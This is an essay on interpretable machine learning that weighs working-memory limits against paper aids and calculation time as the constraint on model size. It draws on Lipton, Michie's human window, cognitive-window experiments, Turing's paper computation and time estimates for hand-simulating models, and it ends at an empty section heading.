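# Mental simulation or reading on paper: what limits the size of an interpretable model

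## Working memory, written models and three kinds of transparency

A machine-learning model is a procedure that a computer fits to data and that turns inputs into an output. For example, a model might turn a patient's age and blood pressure into an estimated risk of death, or the opening words of a sentence into a guess at the next word. Researchers call a model interpretable if a person can understand how it works, and they often deliberately limit such models to a handful of inputs or rules. Many justify this limit by arguing that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, and so cannot understand a model with many more parts.

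But a reader can consult a printed model without having to remember it, so it is unclear why a limit on memory should cap the model's size. George Miller, the psychologist whose 1956 paper made the number seven famous, thought that it should not do so for printed text. In July 1998 Mark Halpern, an editor of technical manuals, wrote to Miller about a new rule at work that no list or procedure in the documentation could exceed seven items, or perhaps nine. The information designer Edward Tufte (2003) reproduced Miller's reply in *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*. Miller had met such rules before, in local laws that limited the number of items on a billboard. He wrote that seven was a limit on immediate recall and on telling apart stimuli that differ in one respect, such as pitch, and that neither had "anything to do with a person's capacity to comprehend printed text".

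Miller was defending lists, though, and a reader does more with a model than read it. To get a prediction, the reader has to combine the model's parts and keep the intermediate results somewhere. So the limit on a model's size depends on what the reader must do with it and what help the reader has.

### Working memory and chunks

Working memory is the small store in which a person keeps information active while using it. Psychologists have mostly measured it by asking people to repeat short lists. Miller's *The Magical Number Seven* reviews one experiment in which the experimenter read lists aloud at one item per second and people had unlimited time to answer. They could repeat about nine binary digits, or about five one-syllable English words.

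Miller was struck by how little the span of immediate memory changed with the kind of item. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits of information (one bit is one yes-or-no choice), and a random English word about 10. Seven digits therefore carry about 23 bits, so if immediate memory held a fixed amount of information, people would recall only two or three words. Miller concluded that it holds a roughly fixed number of chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one unit. A word is one chunk to someone who knows it, however many sounds it contains.

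People can learn to use larger chunks with practice. Miller described how Sidney Smith taught 20 people to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5 and 111 became 7. After five or ten minutes of study their spans rose, but by less than Smith had expected. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic, and could repeat back about 40 binary digits without error.

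In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan (2001) lowered Miller's figure. Cowan estimated that people can hold about four chunks on average, with a range of three to five, when they are prevented from grouping the items or silently repeating them. Someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters "fbicbsibmirs" needs only four chunks for twelve letters, and would otherwise far exceed the limit. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes a later experiment in which Chen and Cowan suppressed silent rehearsal, and people recalled about three chunks whatever the length of the list. Memory span also varies with the material, and *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* collects spans from around eight for digits and close to six for concrete words down to one or two for shaded cubes.

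For printed models, the most useful part of Cowan's paper is his list of excluded experiments. He excluded tasks in which the display stays visible while people answer, because they can report what they remember, then look again and refill their memory. He also excluded tasks in which people must store intermediate results along with the items themselves. His example is a task in which people compare each new item with the one a fixed number of places earlier, so they must keep updating what they remember. This is difficult even when the distance is only three.

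To estimate that working memory holds four items, Cowan set aside tasks that make capacity look larger or smaller than it is. Reading a printed model is like the tasks whose display makes capacity look larger, so four is too low a ceiling on what a reader can consult. Working out a prediction in the head is like the tasks that make capacity look smaller, so four is probably too high for a reader who must also keep a running total.

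The working-memory limit is also hard to apply to models because the number of chunks in a model depends on the reader. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses "cognitive chunks" for the basic units of an explanation and leaves open how many a person can handle. A chunk might be a raw measurement, a derived concept such as "neurological disorder", or a whole example case, which holds far more information than a measurement. Chunks also vary with expertise, since a clinician may group autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions where a layperson sees two unrelated labels. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest that rules and hierarchies can limit how much a person has to process at one time, so a well-organised model could grow without increasing that amount.

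### Three kinds of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) is a standard starting point for the question of what a reader must be able to do. Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the word and meant several different things by it. He separated transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a prediction, such as similar past cases, without necessarily revealing the mechanism. He then divided transparency into simulatability (a person understands the whole model), decomposability (a person understands its parts) and algorithmic transparency (a person understands the algorithm that trained it).

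**Simulatability** is the kind of transparency that leads to size limits. In the strictest sense, Lipton writes, a model is transparent if a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". He also suggests that a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) and work through every calculation behind a prediction in "reasonable" time.

Lipton presents the second statement as if it explained the first, but the two set different requirements. Holding a model in mind means having all of it in memory at once, without consulting anything. Stepping through it means performing its operations one after another, and Lipton's wording gives the reader the parameters to work from. Someone doing long division on a large number steps through the calculation without ever having the whole of it in mind. A model can also be easy to hold in mind but tedious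 to step through by hand, such as "multiply the input by itself fifty times."

Lipton noted that a model can grow much larger without requiring much more work per prediction. His example is the decision tree, a branching set of questions in which each answer determines the next question. If every question has two answers and every path asks *d* questions, the tree contains 2<sup>*d*</sup> − 1 questions, but a single prediction uses only *d* of them. Increasing the depth from 10 to 20 raises the total from 1,023 questions to more than a million, but the number a reader must answer only rises from 10 to 20. Lipton therefore proposed that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and one on the computation that a single prediction takes. A memory limit bears most directly on total size, while a reader with a printout is affected more by the computation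 and by the work of finding the right page.

Lipton conceded that what counts as a "reasonable" time is subjective, though he thought the limits of human cognition kept the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude separate one minute from almost seventeen hours, and both can be reasonable. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a hospital bedside, which someone has to understand quickly, with a scientific question that a researcher may study for hours or days. They also made simulatability testable through forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output. Their definition doesn't specify whether the person may use pencil and paper.

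**Decomposability** requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation, but less understanding of the model as a whole. A question in a decision tree might pick out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model (one that multiplies each input by a number and adds the results) might express how strongly an input is associated with the outcome. A model that uses anonymised or heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable, however short it is. Lipton warned against trusting the parts too readily, even when they look clear. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

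**Algorithmic transparency** concerns training. Lipton noted that for linear models, mathematicians understand the shape of the error surface (how the error changes with the model's parameters) and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. Modern neural networks have no such guarantee. This kind of transparency is defined without reference to the model's size or the reader's memory.

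A model can meet one of these demands and fail another. Lipton granted that linear models are more algorithmically transparent than deep neural networks, but a linear model with very many inputs is no longer simulatable, and one with heavily engineered inputs is no longer decomposable. He concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable just because of their type, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep enough tree. Splitting simulatability into holding a model in mind and stepping through it gives four candidates for what a reader must be able to do, and they imply very different limits on model size.

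### What an external aid can do

A printed page is an external aid, which is anything outside the head that holds or processes information for the reader. Paper offers at least two advantages, though people tend to speak of them as one, and a calculator adds another.

A small demonstration in Derek Jones's *The 7±2 Urban Legend* (2002) separates them. Jones asked readers to multiply 23 by 15 without looking at the page, so they had to remember both numbers, the carries and their place in the procedure. He then asked them to multiply 26 by 12 with the two numbers in view. This seems to take less effort, which Jones explains by saying that readers can see the numbers and so have more room for temporary results in the part of working memory that deals in sounds. Jones reported no measurements, so this is an illustration more than a finding. Even with 26 and 12 in view, though, the reader still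 has to remember 52 and 260 in order to add them at the end.

Writing on paper reduces the need to hold intermediate results in memory. In *Distributed cognition, representation, and affordance*, Zhang and Patel (2006) consider someone multiplying 965 by 273 on paper. The partial products (2,895, 67,550 and 193,000) stay visible in columns until the person adds them to get 263,445. The person still has to remember what the symbols mean, the addition and multiplication tables, and the procedure. A calculator handles the tables and the carrying, but the person still has to choose each operation and copy the right numbers in the right order.

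An aid can display the model, give the reader space to write down intermediate results, and do the arithmetic. A printout only displays the model. Researchers who report that people struggled with a model "on paper" may have given them a printout and nothing to write with, and their result would then be little evidence of what people can do with a worksheet.

Software makes it harder to say whether a person has stepped through a model. Someone who types each multiplication into a calculator is still doing so in Lipton's sense, read generously, but someone who types in the input and reads the final output is not.

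### Four example models

Four models of very different sizes can be used to compare the limits. The smallest is a score that adds five weighted inputs. A bank might take five facts about an applicant, such as their debt ratio and number of late payments, multiply each by its own weight, and add the results. A higher total means a higher risk of default. Real credit scores have a similar form. Lipton noted that FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, and that the company cites interpretability as a reason.

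The next model is a decision tree of depth 5. The reader starts with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient is over 65, and the answer leads to one of two further questions. After five answers the reader reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. A full tree of this depth has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 questions and 32 leaves. Trained trees often have some shorter branches, so 31 is the maximum.

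An additive model replaces each weight of a score with a curve, which plots an input's contribution to the total against its value. The curve for age might stay flat until 50 and then climb steeply, which no single weight could express. The reader finds the patient's value on each curve and adds up the heights. The example has 40 inputs and so 40 curves, but because the contributions are added, a person can study the curve for age without looking at the other 39.

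The largest is GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. It has about 124 million weights, which makes it tiny beside current language models. The weights are stored in large grids of numbers, and the model passes the text through twelve layers of calculation, multiplying and adding at each. Unlike the weight on a debt ratio, a single weight in GPT-2 small has no label to show what it stands for.

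| Model | What the full model contains | What one prediction uses |
|---|---|---|
| Score with five inputs | 5 weights | 5 multiplications and 4 additions |
| Decision tree of depth 5 | up to 31 questions and 32 leaves | up to 5 questions and 1 leaf |
| Additive model | 40 curves | 40 readings and 39 additions |
| GPT-2 small | about 124 million weights | nearly all the weights, at least once each |

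The entries leave out small extras, such as a constant that many scores add at the end. The right-hand column is close to the step count, which is the number of readings, comparisons and arithmetic operations needed to get the output for one input. The time a person would need for those steps has to be calculated separately.

Of the four models, only the tree lets a reader ignore most of what is written down when making any given prediction. It also requires the least help, since a reader can keep their place in the printed tree with a finger and needs no workspace or arithmetic, whereas the additive model requires keeping a running total through 40 readings. Printed at 500 numbers to a page, GPT-2 small would fill about 250,000 pages, and a reader could look up any weight without memorizing any of them.

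## The view that a model must fit in the head

Someone with GPT-2 small's weights printed on 250,000 pages could look up any weight and be no closer to understanding the model. One explanation is that a person understands a model only when they can hold all of it in mind, as Lipton's strictest reading of simulatability requires. If so, working memory limits any interpretable model to a few chunks, three to five by Cowan's estimate or seven by Miller's.

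### The case for sparse models

A sparse model has few inputs, rules, leaves or other parts. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, treat sparsity as a usual part of interpretability for tabular data, where each column (age, say, or number of past strokes) means something by itself. They appeal to Miller's 7±2, but they also argue that a sparse model makes it easier to check for errors and to reason about how the output would change if an input were different.

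The argument about errors has little to do with memory, because a shorter form leaves fewer chances for a mistake whether or not anyone can memorize the model. Rudin and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and that influences bail, parole and sentencing across the United States. It could require more than 130 inputs, and typing mistakes in them have affected the results. If a clerk got one entry in 200 wrong, about 48% of defendants would have at least one mistake in their file with 130 entries, compared with 1.5% with three entries. Rudin and colleagues also say that COMPAS does not seem more accurate than a very sparse decision tree that uses only a couple of variables.

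How much sparsity helps with counterfactuals depends on the model. In a weighted sum, changing one input changes the total by that input's weight times the size of the change. The reader can ignore the other inputs, so this is as easy with 130 inputs as with five. Finding which change would have reversed a decision is harder, because the reader has to compare all the inputs. Trees are harder still, because a different answer near the top leads to a different branch. Sparsity helps in both cases, even when the reader has the model on paper.

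That leaves 7±2 as the only argument here that would tie a model's size to memory, and Rudin and colleagues do not use it when they set up training. Their training objective adds the model's average error to a constant C times a penalty for being hard to interpret. If the penalty counts the leaves of a tree and C is 0.01, a further leaf is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point. The user chooses C according to how much accuracy they are willing to give up for a more interpretable model. They could also set a hard limit of seven leaves, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer seven to twelve.

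Rudin and colleagues also note that a sparser model is not always more interpretable. They list other properties that can matter, such as whether the model divides into sub-models, and whether its output always moves in the same direction as a given input rises. Sparsity is usually irrelevant for photographs, since hardly anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. It also tends to reduce accuracy somewhat, particularly in extremely small models. Rudin and colleagues do see a use for models that people can memorise. Scoring systems, which add up a few points for each risk factor, are typical in medicine and criminal justice because they are small enough to memorise.

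Some caps are much tighter. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, limits a linear regression to two variables and a decision tree to a depth of 2, with four leaves. Such a tree has seven items, counting its three questions and four leaves. Even the smallest of the four example models, the score with five inputs, would be too large, and the tree of depth 5 has up to eight times as many leaves as Honegger allows. These limits are about right for someone who has to keep every number in working memory at once, but they would rule out most models used for anything important.

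### Michie's human window

The best argument for keeping models within human mental limits comes from chess and predates the current literature on interpretability by decades. Donald Michie, professor of machine intelligence at Edinburgh, based it on a program by Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories. Van Emden and Vellino reconstruct the argument in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* and quote Michie's account of what happened.

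Thompson had solved the ending in which one side has a king and queen and the other has a king and rook. The side with the queen can force a win except from a few special starting positions. Thompson's computer worked out the best play for both sides in every position and stored the results in a table. The program generated every legal position, marked those in which one side was already checkmated, and then worked backward one move at a time to find the positions that led there. Michie put the table at about four million entries, while ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, which draws on Thompson's explanation, counts 1.9 million legal positions.

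At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and Canadian champion Lawrence Day, tried to win with the queen while Thompson's table played the defence. Masters can ordinarily win this ending against any human opponent, but Berliner and Day failed repeatedly. ChessBase recounts the same thing happening at a tournament in New Jersey, where top players called the win easy and then could not manage it. Berliner and Day wanted to know the ideas behind the defence, but neither Thompson nor the program could provide them because, as Michie put it, nobody had "condensed" the information "into a form which humans can mentally handle".

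Van Emden and Vellino point out that someone could print Thompson's table like a telephone directory, which would take about 8,000 pages at 500 entries to a page. A beginner with that directory and plenty of time would defend better than Berliner or Day could attack. But each entry only pairs a position with a move, without explaining the move's purpose, and the best move may even look wrong to a master.

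The opposite extreme is a program that stores only the rules of chess and works out every line of play to the end. Anyone who knows the game can understand this program and check that it is correct, but nobody can carry it out because the number of lines grows so quickly. If every position offered ten moves, looking ten moves ahead would mean following ten billion lines.

Some programs fall in between. Van Emden and Vellino describe one that groups positions by shared features and attaches a move to each group. Michie's approach divided the ending into stages, each with a goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The player (or the program) identifies the stage and searches only as far as its goal. With the same ten moves per position, five stages of two moves each require searching 100 lines per stage, or 500 in all, instead of ten billion.

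| How the program chooses a move | Main cost | Can a person see the reasons? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the position in a complete table | Storage | No | Yes |
| Matches the position to a rule that gives a move | Some storage, some checking | Yes, if the features mean something to a player | Yes |
| Matches the position to a stage, then searches for that stage's goal | A few rules, a short search | Yes | Yes, if the stages are few |
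| Searches every line to the end of the game | Calculation | Yes | No |

Michie called the overlap between what people can understand and what they can carry out the human window. He thought designers should find out whether a task has such a window and, if it does, build the program inside it, so that an expert can follow the program while it runs.

van Emden and Vellino add an argument about computing costs that leads to the same region. A pure search gets faster if the program stores some of its results, but each further increase in storage saves less time. A complete table gets smaller with compression, but each further reduction costs more calculation. The cheapest machine that could play the ending would therefore run one of the mixed programs. They admit that this holds only in an idealised market, since any real computer can hold four million entries. It matters more for the full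 game, which has around 10<sup>50</sup> legal positions. At ten bytes each, a complete table would take 10<sup>51</sup> bytes. A program that only searched would need about 10,000 bytes of code and an impossible amount of time. Real chess programs lie between the two, but a program can balance storage against calculation and still be outside the human window. A grandmaster who consulted one would see that it preferred a different move and might still not be convinced, because a bare move comes without reasons.

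Michie sets two requirements for a representation but no limit on its number of items, and a small representation can still fail them. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes a decision tree that Ross Quinlan's learning program produced for another chess ending, king and rook against king and knight. The tree determined whether the side with the knight would lose within three ply (single moves by either player). Using 49 features of the position and 715 examples, the program built a tree with 177 nodes in 34 seconds. The tree ran five times faster than the best program Quinlan could write by hand and was just as accurate, but it was "completely opaque" to a chess master.

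Quinlan's tree would fit on a few sheets of paper, so lack of access does not explain the master's difficulty. Michie reported similar results with other chess material and from industrial partners who worked on circuit-board faults and process control. He gives observations and no measurements, but the observations count against the view that printing a model is enough to make it intelligible.

Michie's remedy was to break a problem into sub-problems, each with its own small rule. WILLARD, a program that forecast severe thunderstorms in the central United States, had thirty modules, each with a single decision rule, arranged on average four levels deep. It could give a full explanation of any forecast. Michie wanted the expert who supplied the examples to ask whether she understood each rule and whether she could check it mentally. The mental check tests memory, but only for one rule at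 a time.

### The cognitive window experiments

Stephen Muggleton, who had worked with Michie in Edinburgh, later helped make the human window testable. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) had a program learn a strategy for a simple game and then used the strategy to teach people. They compared people who saw explanations with people who learned from examples alone. An explanation counted as beneficial if the people who saw it later scored higher on new questions than the other group, and harmful if they scored lower.

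The "cognitive window" has two bounds. One concerns learning the strategy, which consists of clauses (single if-then rules). Ai and colleagues model a learner as searching every possible program of a given length for the right one. With *m* clause templates, *p* basic concepts and at most *j* conditions per clause, there are *m*<sup>*n*</sup>*p*<sup>(1+*j*)*n*</sup> possible programs of *n* clauses. Their game had four templates, two concepts and up to two conditions per clause, so each extra clause multiplies the number of programs by 4 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 32. Two clauses allow 1,024 programs, four allow about a million, and seven allow about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues conjectured that an explanation does harm when this number is more than the group can handle.

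The other bound concerns using the strategy. Ai and colleagues add up the symbols a person must keep track of at every step of applying a rule. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as ten symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself. If the total for following the rule is at least as high as the total for solving the problem from the basic rules of the game, they expect the explanation not to help.

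Ai and colleagues began with noughts and crosses, which they tried on students at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The explanations had no consistent effect. The researchers attributed this to the adults' familiarity with the game, and thought that the pupils were overwhelmed by the amount of information. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands, and each territory carries one or more resources. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. Few people would notice that the winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses.

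The main trial had 90 Mechanical Turk workers. The analysis used the 58 with middling starting scores, 29 in each group, to leave room for improvement. Everyone answered 15 questions before training and 15 after, five each on positions winnable in one, two or three moves. During training, both groups worked through nine positions and learned the right answers, and one group also saw explanations in words and pictures.

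The explanations used the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a winning combination whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, the rule is to choose a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. A player who knows this can count pairs on the board instead of imagining every reply. The group with explanations did better on these questions than the group without (p = 0.028). To win in one move, the rule is to make the winning move. Following that rule is no easier than playing without it, and the explanations made no difference on these questions.

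Winning in three moves takes a longer rule. The player makes one pair, the opponent blocks it, and the player must then be in a position where the two-move rule applies. The full rule has seven clauses. The two groups began with similar scores on these questions, but scores fell after training in the group that saw the explanation (p = 0.005), and Ai and colleagues conclude that the explanation left people worse off than learning on their own. They think people had learned only part of the rule.

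This is good evidence that an explanation can do harm, but weaker evidence for where the window ends. Ai and colleagues estimated the limits, two clauses for the Mechanical Turk workers and four for students at the University of Bamberg, from how much of the strategy people could describe in writing after the test. No one gave a high-quality description of the three-move strategy. The descriptions and the scores came from the same trials, so the scores are not an independent test of the limits. After exclusions, only seven students with explanations and two without remained, and their results were not significant.

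The limit also depends on teaching. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), people with no programming background learned to merge two ordered lists and to sort a jumbled one. Those who learned merging first did better at sorting than those who learned sorting first, and some of them rediscovered efficient sorting methods that divide up the list. A possible reason is that the machine's definition of sorting has five clauses without merging as a ready-made concept, but only three with it. Treating merging as a single concept is chunking in Miller's sense, applied to a procedure.

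Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, then asked whether large language models could write the explanations. The task was to find a faulty gate in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test, the one that comes closest to splitting the possible faults in half. A program learned this strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models turned the rules into plain English. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, rated these explanations above the hand-made templates from the researchers' earlier trials.

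Of the 144 trial participants analysed, 40 had no explanation, 62 read one written by the language models and 42 read a short one written by an expert. They chose tests for circuits, and then for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list, where the same strategy works. The planned comparisons found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three tasks. A further, exploratory analysis covered only the 56 participants who had done well on their first question. On circuits, those with the expert's explanation did better than those without one (p = 0.046) and better than those with the language models' version (p = 0.038). Ai and colleagues attribute this to length, since the expert gave only the core rule and the models wrote much more. That would fit the cognitive window, but a result from one subgroup, chosen after the planned comparisons found no difference,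 is weak evidence. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write better explanations.

### What a reader with the page needs to remember

All of these trials tested people after the explanation was gone. The 2022 study even includes this in its definition of comprehension, which it measures after brief study and "without further sight" of the material. So the trials show how much of a strategy people can learn quickly and apply from memory, but not how people would have played the Island Game with the seven clauses printed next to the board.

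If readers had the explanation on paper, the cognitive window's bound on learning would probably matter much less, because they wouldn't have to work out or memorise the rule. The bound on use would probably remain to some extent, because they would still have to imagine positions that are not yet on the board, though a pencil and a few blank boards would help. To test this, researchers would have to let some people keep the explanation while others recall it.

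Programmers have had the same argument about source code. Jones wrote his paper because people treated 7±2 as a proven fact and used it to limit the complexity of code constructs, which programmers nearly always have on the screen while they read them. He called this an urban legend, but conceded that research on human memory had not yet produced a better rule.

Defenders of the cap have a good reply: people often have to decide without consulting anything. van Emden and Vellino retell a case from the Dutch steel company Hoogovens in the 1970s. A computer controlled a mill that rolled hot slabs into thin sheet, and operators watched over it, ready to step in if it malfunctioned. They could not make sense of what the mill was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when the system was working better than they could have. Then they learned to stand back, and failed to intervene when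 they were needed. A correct manual would have been little use while hot steel was moving through the rollers. But this is one anecdote, which van Emden and Vellino summarise from a 1977 magazine article, and nobody tested whether the operators would have done better with a simpler control program.

Even if the reply is right, it doesn't imply a cap of seven items, or four. What a person knows by heart is mostly in long-term memory, which has no such limit. A doctor can memorise dozens of scoring systems and recall one when a patient needs it. Working memory limits how much of a score the doctor can handle at once at the bedside, so it restricts the size of each score and the arithmetic much more than it restricts how much the doctor can know.

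The other reply is that a reader can look something up without understanding it, as Thompson's table and Quinlan's tree both suggest. This reply is stronger because it holds even for a reader with unlimited time. Someone with the 8,000-page directory can find the best move in any position but cannot say what a group of positions has in common. They also would not notice a misprint, since a wrong entry looks just like a right one.

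But this is an argument for building a model from concepts its readers already have, and such a model need not be small enough to hold in mind. WILLARD's thirty rules were far too many to think about at once. Michie gives a stronger example, a program that diagnosed soybean diseases. The plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen wrote rules for diagnosing 19 diseases, which got 83% of 376 new cases right. After a lot of work he raised this to 93%. Rules that a computer had derived from 307 examples got more than 99% right. Jacobsen could read these rules, and he adopted them as reference material in place of his own.

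## The view that paper holds the model and time sets the limit

Jacobsen kept the soybean rules as reference material, so he never had to hold all of them in mind. Stepping through a model, the second of Lipton's two demands, doesn't require holding it all in mind either. On this view, a printout can hold a model of almost any size, and the time the calculation takes limits the reader.

### A person with pencil and paper

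The classic analysis of calculating on paper is Turing's *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). At the time, a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and Turing tried to work out everything such a person could compute. He justified his definitions by pointing out that human memory is limited.

Turing pictured the paper as a long tape divided into squares, with one symbol in each. The person can observe at most *B* squares at once and has to look again to see more. People read a short string such as 17 as a single symbol, but they cannot tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. If a very long paper cited Theorem 157767733443477, a reader would have to compare the number with the theorem's label figure by figure, perhaps ticking off the figures in pencil.

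The person also has a finite number of "states of mind", which keep track of where the calculation has got to. In one step the person can change one symbol or look at a square a short distance away, and may also change state of mind. Turing thought the limit on states of mind made little difference, because a person can write down extra symbols instead. He imagined someone who does one step at a sitting and then forgets it. This person can still finish the calculation by leaving a note each time that explains how to continue.

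Turing used this analysis to argue that a simple machine could compute anything a person could. For printed models, it matters more that a person can also follow the machine's instructions. Turing described a universal machine, which imitates any other machine when given a description of that machine on its tape. The universal machine's own instructions stay the same however long the description is. So a person who has learned one fixed set of rules could run any program, including GPT-2 small, given enough paper and time.

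Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, gives a more everyday example of a man who can add only single digits but has a scratchpad. To multiply 3 by 4, he writes down a running sum and a counter, and keeps adding 3 until the counter reaches 4. Larger numbers take more additions and more paper but no new rules. Choi adds that the same person multiplies reliably with a pencil and fails without one, but cites no experiment for this.

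If this is right, working memory directly limits the size of each step but not the size of the model. Someone working out a weighted sum needs to keep only one weight, one input and one product in mind at a time, and can write the running total on the worksheet. Four chunks are enough for that, whether the model has five inputs or five thousand.

### From steps to hours

The number of steps depends on the kind of model. A linear model with *p* inputs takes *p* multiplications and about *p* additions. A decision tree of depth *d* takes at most *d* comparisons, although it may have 2<sup>*d*</sup> leaves.

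In a dense neural network, a layer that turns *m* numbers into *n* numbers computes each result as a weighted sum of all *m* inputs, so it has *mn* weights and takes *mn* multiplications and about *mn* additions. The network also applies a simple function to each result, which adds only *n* operations. A dense network therefore takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, however many layers it has.

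*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) simulated how people use explanations, assuming that reading a number or a question takes one second and a rough calculation takes two. At these speeds, the counts above give six seconds for each input of a linear model: two to read the value and its weight, two to multiply them and two to add the product to the total. A question in a tree takes four seconds, counting the comparison as a calculation, and so does a curve in an additive model.

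| Model | Steps for one prediction | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Score with 5 inputs | 10 readings, 10 calculations | 30 seconds |
| Decision tree of depth 5 | 10 readings, 5 comparisons | 20 seconds |
| Decision tree of depth 20 | 40 readings, 20 comparisons | 80 seconds |
| Additive model with 40 curves | 80 readings, 40 additions | under 3 minutes |
| Dense network with 110 weights | 220 readings, 220 calculations | 11 minutes |
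| Linear model with 1,000 inputs | 2,000 readings, 2,000 calculations | 100 minutes |
| GPT-2 small, one token | 248 million readings, 248 million calculations | 24 years |

The arithmetic takes 16 of the 24 years, and both figures assume the reader works around the clock. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year would need about a century.

A reader can follow the deep tree to a prediction in less time than the additive model with 40 curves takes, even though the tree has about a million leaves. Finding the right pages would add little time if the layout were sensible. If each page held five levels of questions and ended in 32 page numbers, the tree would fill about 34,000 pages, and the reader would open four of them.

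The same arithmetic gives a maximum size for any amount of time. In ten minutes a person could work through a linear model with 100 inputs, a dense network with 100 weights, or a tree of depth 150. A full tree of that depth would have around 10<sup>45</sup> leaves, far too many to print, so paper limits the size of trees long before time does. For weighted sums and networks, time is the tighter limit. Lipton left "reasonable" time open to within several orders of magnitude, and going from one minute to 1,000 minutes raises the limit on a linear model from 10 inputs to 10,000. GPT-2 small has about 12,000 times as many parameters as even the larger of these models.

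### Checking the estimates

These times are illustrations. The one for GPT-2 small depends on how the model uses its weights, and one multiplication and one addition per weight is about right for a single token. About 85 million of the weights are in the model's twelve layers. Nearly all the rest are in a table that lists 768 numbers for each of about 50,000 tokens. The model looks up the input tokens in this table and, at the end, uses the whole table again to score every possible next token.

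But this assumes that the reader has already worked through the earlier text and kept the results. A reader starting from nothing with ten tokens would have to work through the twelve layers ten times, at almost eleven years of arithmetic each time, and then do the final scoring, for a total of more than 110 years. To avoid repeating this work for the next token, the reader would have to save about 18,000 numbers per token, or 37 pages at 500 numbers to a page. These saved numbers are a large-scale version of Turing's note of instructions. A reader with a printout but no workspace could not get past the first few sums.

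Two seconds is also optimistic, because it is meant for rough arithmetic with two significant figures. Typing two numbers into a calculator probably takes longer, and long multiplication certainly does. For larger models, the choice of assumption almost stops mattering. Choi puts a large language model at about 10<sup>12</sup> parameters. At four seconds of arithmetic per parameter, each token would take about 127,000 years. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, but even a hundredth of that time is more than a thousand years.

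The shorter calculations can be compared with a real case, the chess program Turochamp, which Turing and his friend David Champernowne wrote in 1948, before any machine could run it. Turing ran it with pencil and paper in a game against a colleague, Alick Glennie. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) gives his time per move as fifteen to twenty minutes in one place and more than half an hour in another. At two seconds per calculation, fifteen to thirty minutes is enough for 450 to 900 calculations.

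The rules call for far more work than that. The player has to look three single moves ahead and score each position by adding up terms such as the square root of the number of moves each piece can make. There are about 9,000 possible positions three single moves into a game, and scoring them all at ten seconds each would take about a day. Turing must have left out most of this work, and Friedel and Kasparov say that he skipped moves he thought clearly inferior.

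In 2004 programmers at the chess software company ChessBase rebuilt the program. Their version chose each move in under five milliseconds but departed from the recorded game in ten places, starting with the first move. Turing had moved his king's pawn two squares and correctly scored the result at 4.2. Moving it one square scores 4.4, because the king is slightly safer. Mathias Feist, who wrote the new version, thinks Turing knew as a chess player that king safety hardly mattered so early in the game, and rejected the shorter move without calculating its score.

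The programmers suspected a mistake of their own, so they asked Ken Thompson to write a separate version, which made most of the same departures. Michie, who had known Turing during the war, told Friedel to look for the bug "in Alan Turing". Champernowne admitted that he and Turing had probably made some slips, because the arithmetic was "extremely tedious with pencil and paper".

Few people could have been better qualified than Turing to carry out the program's calculations by hand, yet he did not produce its output. Some of his departures from the program may be arithmetic errors, but others seem to have happened because he understood chess and skipped calculations whose answers he thought he knew. A reader who does this is predicting the model instead of stepping through it, using prior knowledge that may be wrong about this particular model.

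Errors also build up with the number of steps. Suppose a careful person makes one slip in every thousand readings and calculations. The score with five inputs takes 20 steps, so the chance of finishing without a slip is about 98%. The linear model with 1,000 inputs takes 4,000 steps, and the chance falls to about 2%. Many of those slips would be harmless, because one product out of a thousand may hardly affect the total. A slip in a tree is rarer but can be more serious, since a wrong turn leads to a different leaf. Doing everything twice would catch most mistakes but double the time. Researchers have timed people working through models on worksheets, and those measurements are a better guide than these assumptions.

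### Working from a blank sheet

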